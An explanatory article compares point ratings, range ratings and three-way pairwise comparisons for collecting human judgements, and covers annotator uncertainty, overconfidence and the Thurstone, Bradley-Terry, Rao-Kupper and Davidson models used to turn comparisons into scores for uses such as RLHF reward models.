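# Ranges and Pairwise Comparisons as Alternatives to Point Ratings in Human Feedback

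## What a point rating records and what it leaves out

Developers of machine learning systems rely on people, called annotators, to judge things that a program cannot easily measure, such as how offensive a comment is, how filling a plate of food looks, or which of two chatbot replies is more useful. Each comment, photograph or reply is called an item. Projects usually ask each annotator for one number per item. They could instead ask for a range of plausible ratings, or whether the item is greater than, less than or about equal to another one. These questions produce different data, which affects any model that learns from the answers.

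*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses the comment "Oh, that's just perfect" as an example of a remark whose offensiveness depends on context that the annotator lacks. Three people might each rate its toxicity as 4 on a seven-point scale like the one crowd workers used in *Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021). On that scale, 1 means "Not Toxic at All", 4 means "Somewhat Toxic" and 7 means "Extremely Toxic", and the other numbers have no description.

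Ruth reads the comment as mild sarcasm and is sure that it belongs in the middle of the scale, at 4. Omar cannot tell whether the writer was pleased or sneering. He would give a sincere remark a 2 and a sneer a 6, so he gives the comment a 4. Ines is sure that it is a nasty sneer, but she saves 6 and 7 for slurs and threats, so she gives a 4 to what Ruth would call a 6. The dataset now holds three 4s, and nobody who reads it later can tell that Omar was guessing or that Ines thinks worse of the comment than Ruth does.

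Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020) point out in *Capturing Richer Information* that survey respondents may choose the midpoint of a scale because they are neutral or because they do not know. Surveys usually address this with a separate "don't know" option, which is crude because uncertainty comes in degrees. Omar knows enough to rule out 1 and 7, but with the extra option he has to choose between reporting his best guess and reporting his doubt. A follow-up question about his confidence would capture both, but it doubles the number of answers he has to give, and his confidence may shift between the first answer and the second. Ellerby and colleagues also argue that reducing a range to a point adds noise, because some passing influence may decide which of several acceptable numbers a person picks, so Omar might have typed 2 on another day.

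### Three ways to ask about one item

A point rating is a single value that one annotator gives an item on a scale. A range rating is a lower and an upper bound between which one annotator thinks an item could fall. A three-way comparison is a judgement that one item is greater than, less than or about equal to another. An answer of "about equal" is called a tie.

For the comparison, the annotators need a second comment. "You're being ridiculous." will do, on the assumption that Ruth would place it at 5 and Ines, who is sparing with high numbers, at 3. Omar would put it somewhere near the middle. Their answers might then look like this:

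| Annotator | Point rating | Range rating | Toxicity compared with "You're being ridiculous." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, sure that the comment is mild | 4 | 4 to 4 | Less |
| Omar, unsure how to read it | 4 | 2 to 6 | About equal |
| Ines, sure that it is nasty | 4 | 4 to 4 | Greater |

A range distinguishes Omar from Ruth, but not Ines from Ruth. Both women are sure of their ratings, so they give the same bounds even though they read the numbers differently. A pairwise comparison does show Ines's opinion, because she can judge which comment is worse without using numbers. But the developer doesn't learn where either comment falls on the scale, since two mild comments can produce the same answer as two vile ones.

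Range and pairwise questions can also produce ambiguous answers. Omar answers "about equal" because he cannot tell which comment is worse, but someone else might give the same answer after judging them equally rude. A range can also mean two things, which Ellerby and colleagues illustrate with dice. A range of 2 to 12 for the total of two dice expresses ignorance about a single number, while 1 to 6 is the complete and certain answer to which numbers appear on the faces of one die. Omar's range of 2 to 6 expresses ignorance, because the writer meant one thing and he does not know which. An annotator who thought the comment harmless among friends and cutting among strangers could give the same range without any doubt. Omar also thinks 2 and 6 are both more likely than 4, but his range cannot show this because it includes everything between its bounds.

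### Why ratings of the same item differ

Several people usually judge each item, and their ratings vary. Part of this variation may come from ambiguity, which is an individual annotator's uncertainty about where an item belongs. Chen (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, gives the example of a photograph too dark for the annotator to tell whether it shows a person. Ambiguity can also arise when the scale is finer than the annotator's opinion. For example, a diner with no strong feelings about a mediocre restaurant may be unsure how many stars out of five to give it.

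Annotators disagree when they have different views about where an item belongs. They can disagree even when none of them finds the item ambiguous. For example, one person may be sure that a swear word is enough to make a comment toxic, while another is sure that it is not. A single annotator can report ambiguity, but detecting disagreement requires comparing several people's answers.

Ambiguity and disagreement are worth separating because more context helps with ambiguity, while discussion or a clearer rule helps with disagreement. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes teaching assistants who grade open-ended answers. A badly designed question can lead to an answer from which no grader can tell what the student understood. If the rubric doesn't cover a case, each grader applies a personal standard, and the grades diverge even though every grader is certain. Showing Omar the message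 that "Oh, that's just perfect." replied to would probably settle his doubts, but it would do little for two people who differ over swearing. With one point rating per person, a manager sees only the spread and has to guess at the remedy. Ranges let the manager measure the two separately, roughly by the width of each person's range for ambiguity and the distance between people's ranges for disagreement.

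Terminology varies across the field. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) use "ambiguity" only for instructions that do not settle the answer, and "impossibility" for items that lack the necessary information. They would call Omar's trouble impossibility. The wider sense of "ambiguity", one person's doubt whatever its cause, fits range ratings better because a range shows how unsure the annotator is but not why.

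Errors, by contrast, are answers with no valid reason behind them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and technical faults in the interface as examples. An annotator who means 1 and clicks 7 has made an error, and so has one who scans for rude words instead of reading. People generally withdraw an error when they see it again, while Ines would stand by her 4. But asking twice does not reliably identify errors. In the illustration that Chew and colleagues give for "Oh, that's just perfect.", both annotators switch between "offensive" and "not offensive" from one session to the next because of the remark itself rather than a lapse of attention.

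Harvey and colleagues warn that managers who treat all low agreement as error may reject annotators' work and refuse to pay them when the task itself was at fault. They also warn against taking high agreement as proof of quality, because annotators can all misread the concept in the same way.

The remaining source of variation is scale use, people's habits in choosing numbers. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) calls such a habit a response style, a particular way of using a rating scale regardless of the item. Some people rate everything high, and others favor the ends of the scale. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine two reviewers scoring papers between 0 and 1, a lenient one who never goes below 0.6 and a strict one who never goes above 0.4. Even the lenient reviewer's least favorite paper will score higher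 than the strict reviewer's favorite. Scale use can therefore make two people who hold the same view appear to disagree. It can also hide disagreement, as it does with Ruth and Ines.

Rescaling each person's ratings to a common average and spread can correct for differences in how people use the scale, if those differences are simple. In Wang and Shah's other example, one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9, and no uniform shift can correct that. Rescaling can also remove real differences of opinion. The ratings in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) expressed how likely an event was, and the researchers deliberately left them raw. Someone whose ratings stay near the middle of such a scale may simply think that most of the events could go either way.

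A project can also use anchors to try to prevent the problem. An anchor is a label, or an example already placed on the scale, that shows what a position means. "Somewhat Toxic" is a loose anchor because Ruth and Ines can both accept it and still mean different things by 4. The Goldilocks procedure adds comments that other people have already placed, so annotators can compare a new comment with them while setting its range.

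### Order and the size of differences

Ordinal information gives only the order of items, while cardinal information also gives the size of the differences between them. For example, the order in which runners finish a race is ordinal. Their times are cardinal, because they show whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute.

Point ratings look cardinal because they are numbers. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) separates two questions that determine whether they can be read that way. The first is whether people use the scale alike, so that your 6 out of 10 means the same as mine. The second is whether the steps on the scale are equal. Even if everybody used the scale alike, a step from 1 to 2 may stand for a small change in the thing being rated and a step from 6 to 7 for a large one. Ellerby and colleagues note that researchers generally accept the five-point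 agreement scale as ordinal, then often analyse it as if the points were evenly spaced. Anyone who averages 2 and 6 to get 4 is assuming that the distance from 2 to 4 equals the distance from 4 to 6.

A pairwise comparison avoids this difficulty because it records only which response is better, not by how much. As a result, large and small differences look the same. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of two language models that answer three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical mistake on one prompt, and model B is a little better written on the other two. B wins two of the three comparisons, although most people would much rather have A.

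Order is enough to pick the better of two replies to one prompt. But a developer who has to trade an improvement in one place against a loss in another also needs to know how large each is, and training makes such trade-offs constantly. Scores might supply those sizes if people's habits in using the scale don't distort them. Wang and Shah dispute the common belief that when those habits are unknown, only the ranking in a set of scores is usable.

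### What the judgements are for

Many of these judgements are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training models towards goals that are hard to write down. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already respond to users' questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, they have the language model write responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the standard form, outlined in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), annotators see two responses and choose the better one. The reward model learns scores that predict these choices,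 usually through the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of being chosen. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes training on example answers and on tasks with checkable solutions. RLHF differs from these in using a reward model in place of the annotators, who never see most of the responses it scores. If the form offers only "A" or "B", Omar has to guess, and his guess is recorded in the training data in exactly the same way as Ruth's confident choice.

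People also judge models that are already trained. They rate summaries and translations for qualities such as fluency and relevance, which automatic measures capture poorly, and they compare the outputs of rival models for public leaderboards. Annotators may also label a fixed set of items once, so that developers can check how closely each new model's answers match the labels. These test sets often keep one combined label per item. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) cautions that models trained and evaluated on such labels may reproduce the majority's perspective and fail to reflect human uncertainty. Researchers increasingly have language models do the scoring, and *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) recommends trying more than one rating scale and comparing the results with suitable human labels where these exist. This comparison can't test for anything the human labels leave out.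 If a model gave "Oh, that's just perfect." a 4, it would match Ruth, Omar and Ines exactly, but the match would not show whether the model had also taken the comment for mild sarcasm.

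## Asking annotators for a range

An annotator who gives a range has to decide where each end goes, which is hard to do from the numbers on a rating scale alone. In Goldilocks, an interface built by Chen and colleagues, annotators compare the item with others already placed on the scale and set the bounds where the answers stop being clear. Other researchers let annotators draw a range freely, which takes less preparation, but annotators can then mean different things by the range.

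### The Goldilocks procedure

The annotator sees a slider with text labels such as "Somewhat Toxic" and, as anchors, five to seven earlier items spread as far apart along the scale as possible. As the annotator drags a handle, the interface also shows the closest placed item on either side of the handle, next to the new item. The anchors help the annotator find the right region, and the close neighbors help with the exact position.

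If Omar had to place "Oh, that's just perfect.", he would go through these steps:

1. He starts with the left handle at the bottom of the scale and moves it up past every comment that he is sure is less toxic. He stops at the first one that he cannot confidently call less toxic. This is his lower bound.
2. He starts with the right handle at the top and moves it down past every comment that he is sure is more toxic, again stopping when he is no longer sure. This is his upper bound. If he had no doubts at all, the two handles could meet.
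3. The interface adds his finished range to the scale, where it can serve as an anchor for the next comment.

The anchors usually have ranges of their own. While Omar looks for his lower bound, the interface shows each anchor at its upper bound, and while he looks for his upper bound, it shows each anchor at its lower bound. If an anchor runs from 2 to 3 and Omar is sure that his comment is worse, he has to move his handle past 3, so his range begins above the end of the anchor's range. Ranges that don't overlap therefore belong to items he could tell apart, which makes it possible to derive comparisons from them.

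A new project has no placed items, so Goldilocks has a separate starting procedure. The interface draws a random sample of items, and someone drops some and draws others until the set is varied enough. That person then arranges the set along the scale, comparing the items with each other and moving them as needed. The project's designer or an expert can do this alone, or several annotators can do it and pool their placements. Each starting item gets a single position instead of a range. Chen and colleagues tried asking for ranges at this stage, but found it infeasible because people had nothing to compare the items with. The project can later take the starting items off the scale and have annotators place them again with ranges.

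Relying on anchors has drawbacks. If an anchor is hard to place, annotators will struggle to tell other items from it, and their ranges will widen because of the anchor rather than the new item. If the starting set contains nothing extreme, there is no room on the scale for an extreme item that turns up later. A scale with hundreds of items also becomes so crowded that a tiny movement of the handle passes many of them at once.

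Chen and colleagues tested the interface only on photographs and very short comments. They point out that a summary of a news article can reasonably be compared only with other summaries of the same article, and that long texts would need a different layout. Both problems would also affect chatbot replies, which are often long and can reasonably be compared only with other replies to the same prompt.

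### Testing the anchors

The first two Goldilocks studies tested the anchors without the ranges. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, placed each item at a single point on a slider. They judged how toxic Wikipedia comments were, how filling the food in photographs looked, and how old the people in portraits were.

In the first study, one group saw a scale with text labels and the other saw a scale with seven example items instead. Ten people in each group judged every item. Chen and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard error of the ten ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

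| Task | Standard error with text labels | Standard error with example anchors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.0735 | 0.0638 | 13% lower |
| How filling the food looks | 0.0637 | 0.0555 | 13% lower |
| Age | 0.0277 | 0.0444 | 61% higher |

All three differences were statistically significant. Multiplying a standard error by the square root of ten gives the typical spread of individual ratings. For toxicity, examples modestly reduced this spread, from about 1.4 points to 1.2 on a seven-point scale. For age, they increased it from roughly five years to eight, if the whole scale covers 60 years.

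Chen and colleagues think that examples failed for age because people already share a scale for it. Everyone knows what 40 years means, whereas "Somewhat Toxic" is open to interpretation. Replacing the number 40 with a photograph of a 40-year-old takes away information, because the annotator also has to guess the age of the person in the example. Annotators who saw examples also used less of the scale, and their highest ratings were lower on average. The researchers suggest that these annotators hesitated to give higher ratings because they were unsure about the older faces in the examples.

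This explanation came after the results and may not account for all of them. Disagreement about photographs of younger people was also much higher with examples, even though hesitation about the top of the scale should matter less there. Still, the practical lesson is to show text labels and examples together, as the full Goldilocks interface does. The study also measured only agreement, and examples could make annotators agree more without making their ratings more accurate.

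The second study tested whether people become more consistent when they can see their own earlier placements. Each person placed 20 items, and the 10th and 20th were repeats of the first. One group saw only three fixed examples. People in the other group also saw the items they had already placed, except the repeated one. The researchers compared how far people moved the item on its first repeat with how far they moved it on its second.

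Seeing earlier placements made no significant difference for any of the three tasks. In the toxicity task, people grew more consistent with practice whether or not they saw them. Seeing them may have helped in the 30% of sessions where people's first change to an item's placement was largest. For food, the median second change in these sessions was 8% of the first when people saw their own placements and 26% when they did not. For toxicity, the figures were 19% and 31%. But each of these groups contained only 12 to 15 sessions, too few to test the difference properly.

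Only the third study collected ranges, and it evaluated them by how well they predicted other people's pairwise comparisons. The evidence that people can use a range to express uncertainty comes mostly from survey research.

### Ranges in surveys

Ellerby and colleagues had people answer survey questions by drawing an ellipse across a scale. The software records where the left and right edges fall, so a single gesture gives both bounds of the range. A vertical line means the respondent is certain of one exact value, and an ellipse around the whole scale means "don't know".

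In a test of the format, 40 people, most of them from the University of Nottingham, each answered 63 questions. Some questions were included only to check whether people could use the format. For example, participants read the life expectancy of various pets from a chart, such as 15 to 20 years for a cat, and copied it onto the scale. The widths of the ranges they drew correlated strongly with those in the chart (0.89 on average).

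Other questions varied in how clear they were. When participants rated how well adjectives described them, they drew wider ranges for rare words such as "garrulous" than for common ones such as "talkative", and the widest for invented words such as "brendacious". When they counted blue marbles in a picture, their ranges covered about 2% of the scale on average if every marble was a solid color, and 21% if some were part blue and part yellow.

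A range can express only the ambiguity that a person has noticed. For one question, participants had to say what a recycling rate of 10% would become if it increased by 50%, which could mean either 15% or 60%. Only a minority drew a range that covered both readings, and most people apparently settled on one. Ruth's range of 4 to 4 for "Oh, that's just perfect." likewise shows that she is sure of her reading, but the comment may have others that she hasn't noticed.

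Some participants also followed their habits from ordinary questionnaires and marked the exact center of the scale for an invented word, instead of circling the whole scale. Participants liked the format, rating it 4.5 out of 5 on average, although they had no other format in the study to compare it with.

If people are allowed to be vague, they might put less effort into their best guess. Ellerby and Wagner (2022), in *Does Permitting Uncertain Estimates Help or Hinder the Wisdom of Crowds?*, tested this by showing 80 people a jar of sweets. Half of them gave single estimates of its weight and of the number of sweets in each of four colors, and the other half drew ranges. On a scale of 120, the midpoints of the ranges were off by an average of 22.8 and the single estimates by 23.5, but the difference was not significant. Averaging the estimates across people reduced the errors to 15.5 for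 ranges and 18.4 for single estimates. So drawing ranges didn't seem to make people's guesses worse.

The researchers had also hoped to improve the group's estimate by giving more weight to people with narrow ranges. This wouldn't have worked for the jar, because narrow ranges were no more accurate than wide ones. The researchers then ran a small pilot in which 22 people estimated the number of penguins in photographs. A prize went to the person whose ranges contained the right answer most often, with ties going to the narrowest ranges. This time, wider ranges did go with larger errors. But unlike the jar task, the pilot rewarded good ranges and let people get closer to the truth by counting carefully, and it could not show which difference mattered. Annotation projects often lack both features, because a subjective rating has no agreed answer for annotators to work towards or be rewarded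 for including in their range.

### Comparing the widths of ranges

A wide range might reflect the annotator as much as the item. *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses* (Kloft, Snijder and Heck, 2024) describes a study in which 224 people used a slider with two handles to rate how well various adjectives had described them over the past year. The width of the range was supposed to show how much their behavior varied between situations. People's widths were fairly stable when they repeated the survey six to eight weeks later, with correlations of at least 0.73. But people who gave wide ranges for adjectives about extraversion also gave them for adjectives about conscientiousness, with correlations of at least 0.94, so the widths provided almost no information specific to either trait. This could be because some people habitually draw wide ranges, although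 some people's behavior may also vary more in general.

Such a habit doesn't seem to carry over to every kind of question. The University of Marburg's *New Preprint on Discriminant Validity of Interval Response Formats* (2024) summarizes a study in which Kloft and Heck compared several tasks and found no strong tendency towards wide or narrow ranges across all of them. This is only partly reassuring for annotation, where a person usually does one task many times. It seems safer to compare an annotator's range for one item with their ranges for other items than to assume that the person with the widest range is the least sure.

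Widths also depend on the position of the range, because there is less room near the ends of the scale. Kloft, Siepe and Heck (2025), in *The Interval Consensus Model*, adjust for this. On a scale from 0 to 1, with a lower bound L and an upper bound U, they calculate the width as

√(2/3) × ln[(U − L) / √(L × (1 − U))]

The width score measures the range relative to the space left on both sides. A range from 0.40 to 0.50 scores about −1.2, while a range from 0.80 to 0.90 scores about −0.8, so a range of the same length counts as wider near the end of the scale. The researchers first add a small constant to the range and to the space on each side, because the formula fails when a range touches the end of the scale. They describe the adjustment as a practical assumption and do not claim that people think this way.

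A project can avoid some of these problems by asking about certainty separately. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), three annotators rated how subjective 1,000 texts were on a slider from 0 to 100, then marked whether they were "not at all", "partially" or "entirely" certain. This method is easy to explain, and annotators don't have to set a second bound. But someone who is partially certain of a 50 might be hesitating between 45 and 55 or between 20 and 80, and only a range would show which.

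### Three meanings of a range

The dice example separated two meanings of a range, and Goldilocks adds a third:

- **An acceptable range** contains every placement that the annotator would consider right. Kloft and colleagues give the example of the word "often", which might suit any probability from 60% to 80%.
- **A confidence interval** expresses uncertainty about a single true value, such as the age of a person in a photograph.
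- **An indistinguishable zone** is the part of the scale where the annotator cannot tell the item from others already placed there.

Suppose Ruth has to give a range for the comment "Oh, that's just perfect", which she is sure is mild sarcasm. If she has to include every acceptable rating, she might answer 3 to 5, because she wouldn't object if a colleague chose 3 or 5. If she has to show where she thinks the correct rating lies, she would answer 4 to 4. In Goldilocks, she would stop at comments that strike her as equally mild, so her bounds would depend on where those comments are on the scale. Adding more examples could narrow her range even though she had learned nothing new about the comment.

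The instructions determine which of these an annotator gives, and they also determine what it means for the range to be too narrow:

| Meaning | Possible instruction | When the range is too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable range | Mark every rating you would accept for this comment. | It leaves out a rating that the annotator would accept. |
| Confidence interval | Mark a range that you are 90% sure contains the correct rating. | Ranges like it miss the correct rating more than 10% of the time. |
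| Indistinguishable zone | Stop at the first comment that you cannot confidently call less toxic, then do the same from above. | The annotator cannot reliably tell the item from comments outside the range. |

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) asks raters for acceptable ranges in a set of tests for AI models. A rater reads a test question and gives the levels of a trait, from −3 to +3, at which the answer marked as correct really is correct. A range of 1 to 3 means that the rater judges the answer to be right at all of those levels, not that the rater is unsure which level is right. For the jar of sweets, Ellerby and Wagner instead told people to cover the part of the scale where they believed the correct value lay, which makes the range a confidence interval without a stated confidence level.

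Participants in the earlier ellipse study were told to draw a wider ellipse if they were unsure, but also to include every correct value if there was more than one. Ellerby and colleagues acknowledge that the format isn't designed to distinguish uncertainty from multiple correct values.

Even precise instructions for drawing the bounds can leave some doubt about what a range means if the question is unclear. In the Goldilocks toxicity task, annotators had to estimate how strongly the writer intended to offend, which is a fact about the writer, so an annotator might treat the range as a confidence interval. But the definition they read described a toxic comment as one "likely to make you leave a discussion", which concerns the reader. An annotator could be sure about the writer's intent but unsure about the effect on readers, or the reverse.

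### Ranges that are too narrow

When people estimate facts, their confidence intervals are usually too narrow. Psychologists measure this with the hit rate, the share of intervals that contain the right answer. Someone who gives 90% confidence intervals for the lengths of many rivers should have a hit rate of about 90%. Moore and Healy call the problem overprecision and write that the actual hit rate is below 50%.

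Experts' intervals don't necessarily contain the true value more often than novices' do. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and university students for intervals on questions about the technology industry and the students' university. Experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth, which should have raised their hit rate, but they were also narrower, which lowered it. The two effects canceled out. A project that hires specialists as annotators may therefore get better estimates but no better information about how far to trust them.

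Asking for each end of a range separately can reduce overconfidence. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes an experiment by Soll and Klayman in which some people gave a single 80% interval. Others gave a number they were 90% sure was too low, then one they were 90% sure was too high. Both methods should produce the same range, since each leaves a 10% chance of error on either side, but people who set the bounds separately were less overconfident. One proposed reason is that the second question makes them reconsider the problem from the other direction.

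Annotators using Goldilocks also give the bounds one at a time, although Chen and colleagues did not test whether this prevents narrow ranges. With an ellipse, annotators give both bounds at once. Ellerby and colleagues acknowledge that this may make people more overconfident, but accept that risk because asking for several answers would take more effort.

Another approach is to let people choose the range first and then ask how confident they are in it. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and then rated their confidence that the range was right. The 80% intervals contained the right answer 68.1% of the time, which still shows overconfidence but less than earlier studies had found. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin found that overconfidence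 nearly disappeared when people judged the probability that a given interval contained the answer, instead of producing the interval themselves.

People can also divide the scale into sections and assign each a probability, totaling 100%. In a dissertation by Haran, this method gave significantly higher hit rates than asking for 90% intervals or for separate upper and lower estimates. It would also suit Omar, who thinks 2 and 6 are both more likely than 4, because he could put most of the probability on those two points. Chen and colleagues decided against a similar method for Goldilocks because they thought annotators would have little to guide them in dividing the weights.

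Practice can also help, but *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that it requires clear and immediate feedback, which is rare. Annotators could get such feedback when estimating the ages of people in photographs, but for rating the toxicity of a comment, project organizers would first have to decide whose answer counts as correct.

This difficulty also limits how far the research on overconfidence applies to ranges in general. A hit rate requires a true value, so it applies directly to confidence intervals but not to acceptable ranges, which have no single value to hit. An acceptable range can still be too narrow, as when someone overlooks the second meaning of "increase by 50%", but overlooking a possibility does not necessarily mean being too certain of a fact.

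Ellerby and colleagues compared the two kinds of range in another of their marble tasks. Participants saw five rows of seven marbles, each blue or yellow, and drew one ellipse to show how many blue marbles the rows contained. At first the screen hid six marbles in every row, then three, then none. When people could see that the rows differed, the widths of their ellipses matched the difference almost exactly. When marbles were hidden, the ellipses widened by only about 78% of the amount needed to cover every possible number. The researchers interpret this as the usual overconfidence about unknown facts, and suggest that asking people to think about a set of values might reduce it.

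That interpretation may be too harsh on the participants. Six hidden marbles could include anywhere from zero to six blue ones, but the extremes are unlikely. If each marble had an even chance of being blue, a range of one to five would contain the true number about 97% of the time for a single row, and about 85% of the time for all five rows, even though it covers only two-thirds of the possible width. Participants' midpoints suggest they assumed roughly even chances, so some of their narrow ranges may have been sensible. They were not told to be 90% sure or to cover every possibility, so it is hard to say how wide their ranges should have been.

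Overconfidence could also affect an indistinguishable zone, because an annotator who is too sure of small differences will move the handles too far inwards. Asking for the comparisons directly can check for this. If Omar says that his comment is worse than one just below his range, and says the opposite the next day, his range was too narrow. Ranges can also be too wide. In the third Goldilocks study, some pairs of items had overlapping ranges even though other annotators had told them apart when comparing them directly.

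## Asking which of two items is greater, less or about equal

An annotator can compare two comments without using a scale, but a project sorting hundreds of comments by toxicity still needs a number for each one. Statistical models can use the annotators' answers to estimate these numbers, which are called latent scores because nobody observes them directly.

### From answers to scores

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published one of these models in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples several times will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. Thurstone concluded that a sample makes a slightly better or worse impression each time a person looks at it, and that the person picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment. A much better sample wins almost every time, while two close samples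 get mixed answers, so the share of answers for each sample shows how far apart they are.

In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the impressions of every item follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. With this standard deviation as the unit of the scale, and s as an item's score,

P(i beats j) = Φ[(sᵢ − sⱼ) / √2]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the √2 is there because both impressions vary. If annotators call one comment more toxic than another 75% of the time, the two comments' scores differ by about 0.95.

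Case V can mislead if some items are more ambiguous than others. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagines three specimens, A, B and C. Impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as those of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. C is also 1.5 times as far from B as B is from A. People still prefer C to B as often as they prefer B to A, 71% of the time, because the extra variation offsets the extra distance. Case V would therefore space the three evenly.

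Thurstone developed the model for one person who judges each pair many times, whereas annotation projects usually ask many people once each. He thought the model would also work for a group as long as the group was not split by prejudices about particular features. If annotators are split over swearing, for example, their impressions form two clusters, and a single score may fall between them, where nobody would put the comment.

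The Bradley-Terry model, which most reward models use, has a logistic curve instead of a normal one:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

If an item's strength is π = e^s, the same formula becomes πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). An item three times as strong as another wins three comparisons out of four, and their scores differ by 1.10. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model usually fits data about as well as Thurstone's, although their scores are in different units.

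The Bradley-Terry model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made, because its odds multiply. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, A should beat C with odds of 6 to 1.

To find the scores, a computer can start with arbitrary ones and calculate how many comparisons each item should have won. It then raises the scores of items that won more often than that, lowers the scores of items that won less often, and repeats this until the expected wins match the actual ones.

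### Why the scores can shift

Both formulas depend only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 0, 1 and 3 fit the answers exactly as well as 10, 11 and 13. Software usually chooses among such sets with an arbitrary rule, such as making the scores add up to zero. Under that rule, a comment with a score of 0 is average for its set.

This freedom becomes a problem if the comparisons fall into separate groups. Suppose annotators compare comments within a gaming forum and within a news site, but never between the two. Adding 10 to every gaming score would not change the fit, so we cannot tell from the data which site is more toxic. All the items can be put on one scale only if the comparisons form a connected network, in which a chain of comparisons links any item to any other.

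A few comparisons between the sites would connect the network but might still not be enough. If raters judged the gaming comment more toxic every time, moving the two groups further apart would always improve the fit, and the gap would grow without limit. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives a condition from Ford's 1957 work that rules this out. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other.

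Annotators usually compare two chatbot replies to the same prompt, so the comparisons for different prompts are disconnected. The data for a reward model therefore don't directly show whether a good answer to one prompt deserves a higher score than a good answer to another.

### Adding ties

Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model have no place for "about equal". Suppose that out of 12 annotators, 6 call the first of two comments more toxic, 2 call it less toxic and 4 call it a tie. A project that wants to use the Bradley-Terry model anyway has several options:

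- It can discard the ties. The first comment then wins 6 to 2, a score difference of 1.10.
- It can count each tie as half a win for both comments, as some chatbot rankings have done according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). The result is 8 to 4, a difference of 0.69.
- It can count each tie as a full win for both. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, chose this method for its simplicity. The result is 10 to 6, a difference of 0.51, because each tie now has the weight of two ordinary answers.

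The same 12 answers can therefore produce a difference of 1.10 or less than half of that. Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 avoids the arbitrary choice by explaining where ties come from. They reasoned that people cannot notice very small differences. In their model, an annotator perceives the true score difference, d, plus some random error. If the perceived difference is above a threshold τ, the annotator answers "greater". If it is below −τ, the answer is "less", and anything in between is a tie. With the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model,

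P(greater) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − τ))

P(less) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + τ))

P(tie) = 1 − P(greater) − P(less)

Rao and Kupper's own parameter is θ = e^τ. In terms of strengths, the probabilities become

P(greater) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + θπⱼ)

P(less) = πⱼ / (θπᵢ + πⱼ)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)πᵢπⱼ / [(πᵢ + θπⱼ)(θπᵢ + πⱼ)]

For example, if the score difference is 1 and θ is 2, the strengths can be 2.718 and 1, since only their ratio matters. The probability of "greater" is 2.718 / (2.718 + 2), or 0.576. The probability of "less" is 1 / (2 × 2.718 + 1), or 0.155. That leaves 0.269 for a tie. If θ were 1, the threshold would be zero, ties would disappear, and the model would reduce to Bradley-Terry.

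In this example, "greater" is 3.7 times as likely as "less", although the ratio of the strengths is only 2.7. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain that Davidson wanted to avoid this. He followed the economist's and psychologist's rule known as Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options should equal the ratio of their strengths. In Davidson's model of 1970, the probabilities of "greater", "less" and a tie are in the ratio

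πᵢ : πⱼ : ν√(πᵢπⱼ)

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. With θ = 2 and ν = 1, both models give equally good items a one-in-three chance of a tie, but they diverge as the items move apart:

| Score difference | Rao-Kupper: greater / tie / less | Davidson: greater / tie / less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.576 / 0.269 / 0.155 | 0.506 / 0.307 / 0.186 |
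| 3 | 0.909 / 0.066 / 0.024 | 0.786 / 0.175 / 0.039 |

As the gap between two items grows, the probability of a tie falls more slowly in Davidson's model than in the Rao-Kupper model, so a project can compare the two by checking how often annotators declare a tie between items that are far apart. Fitted to only the 12 answers above, the Rao-Kupper model gives a difference of 0.80, and Davidson's gives 1.10, the same as discarding the ties. With more items, ties do affect Davidson's scores. If annotators compare every pair equally often, his model ranks the items in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, as *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes.

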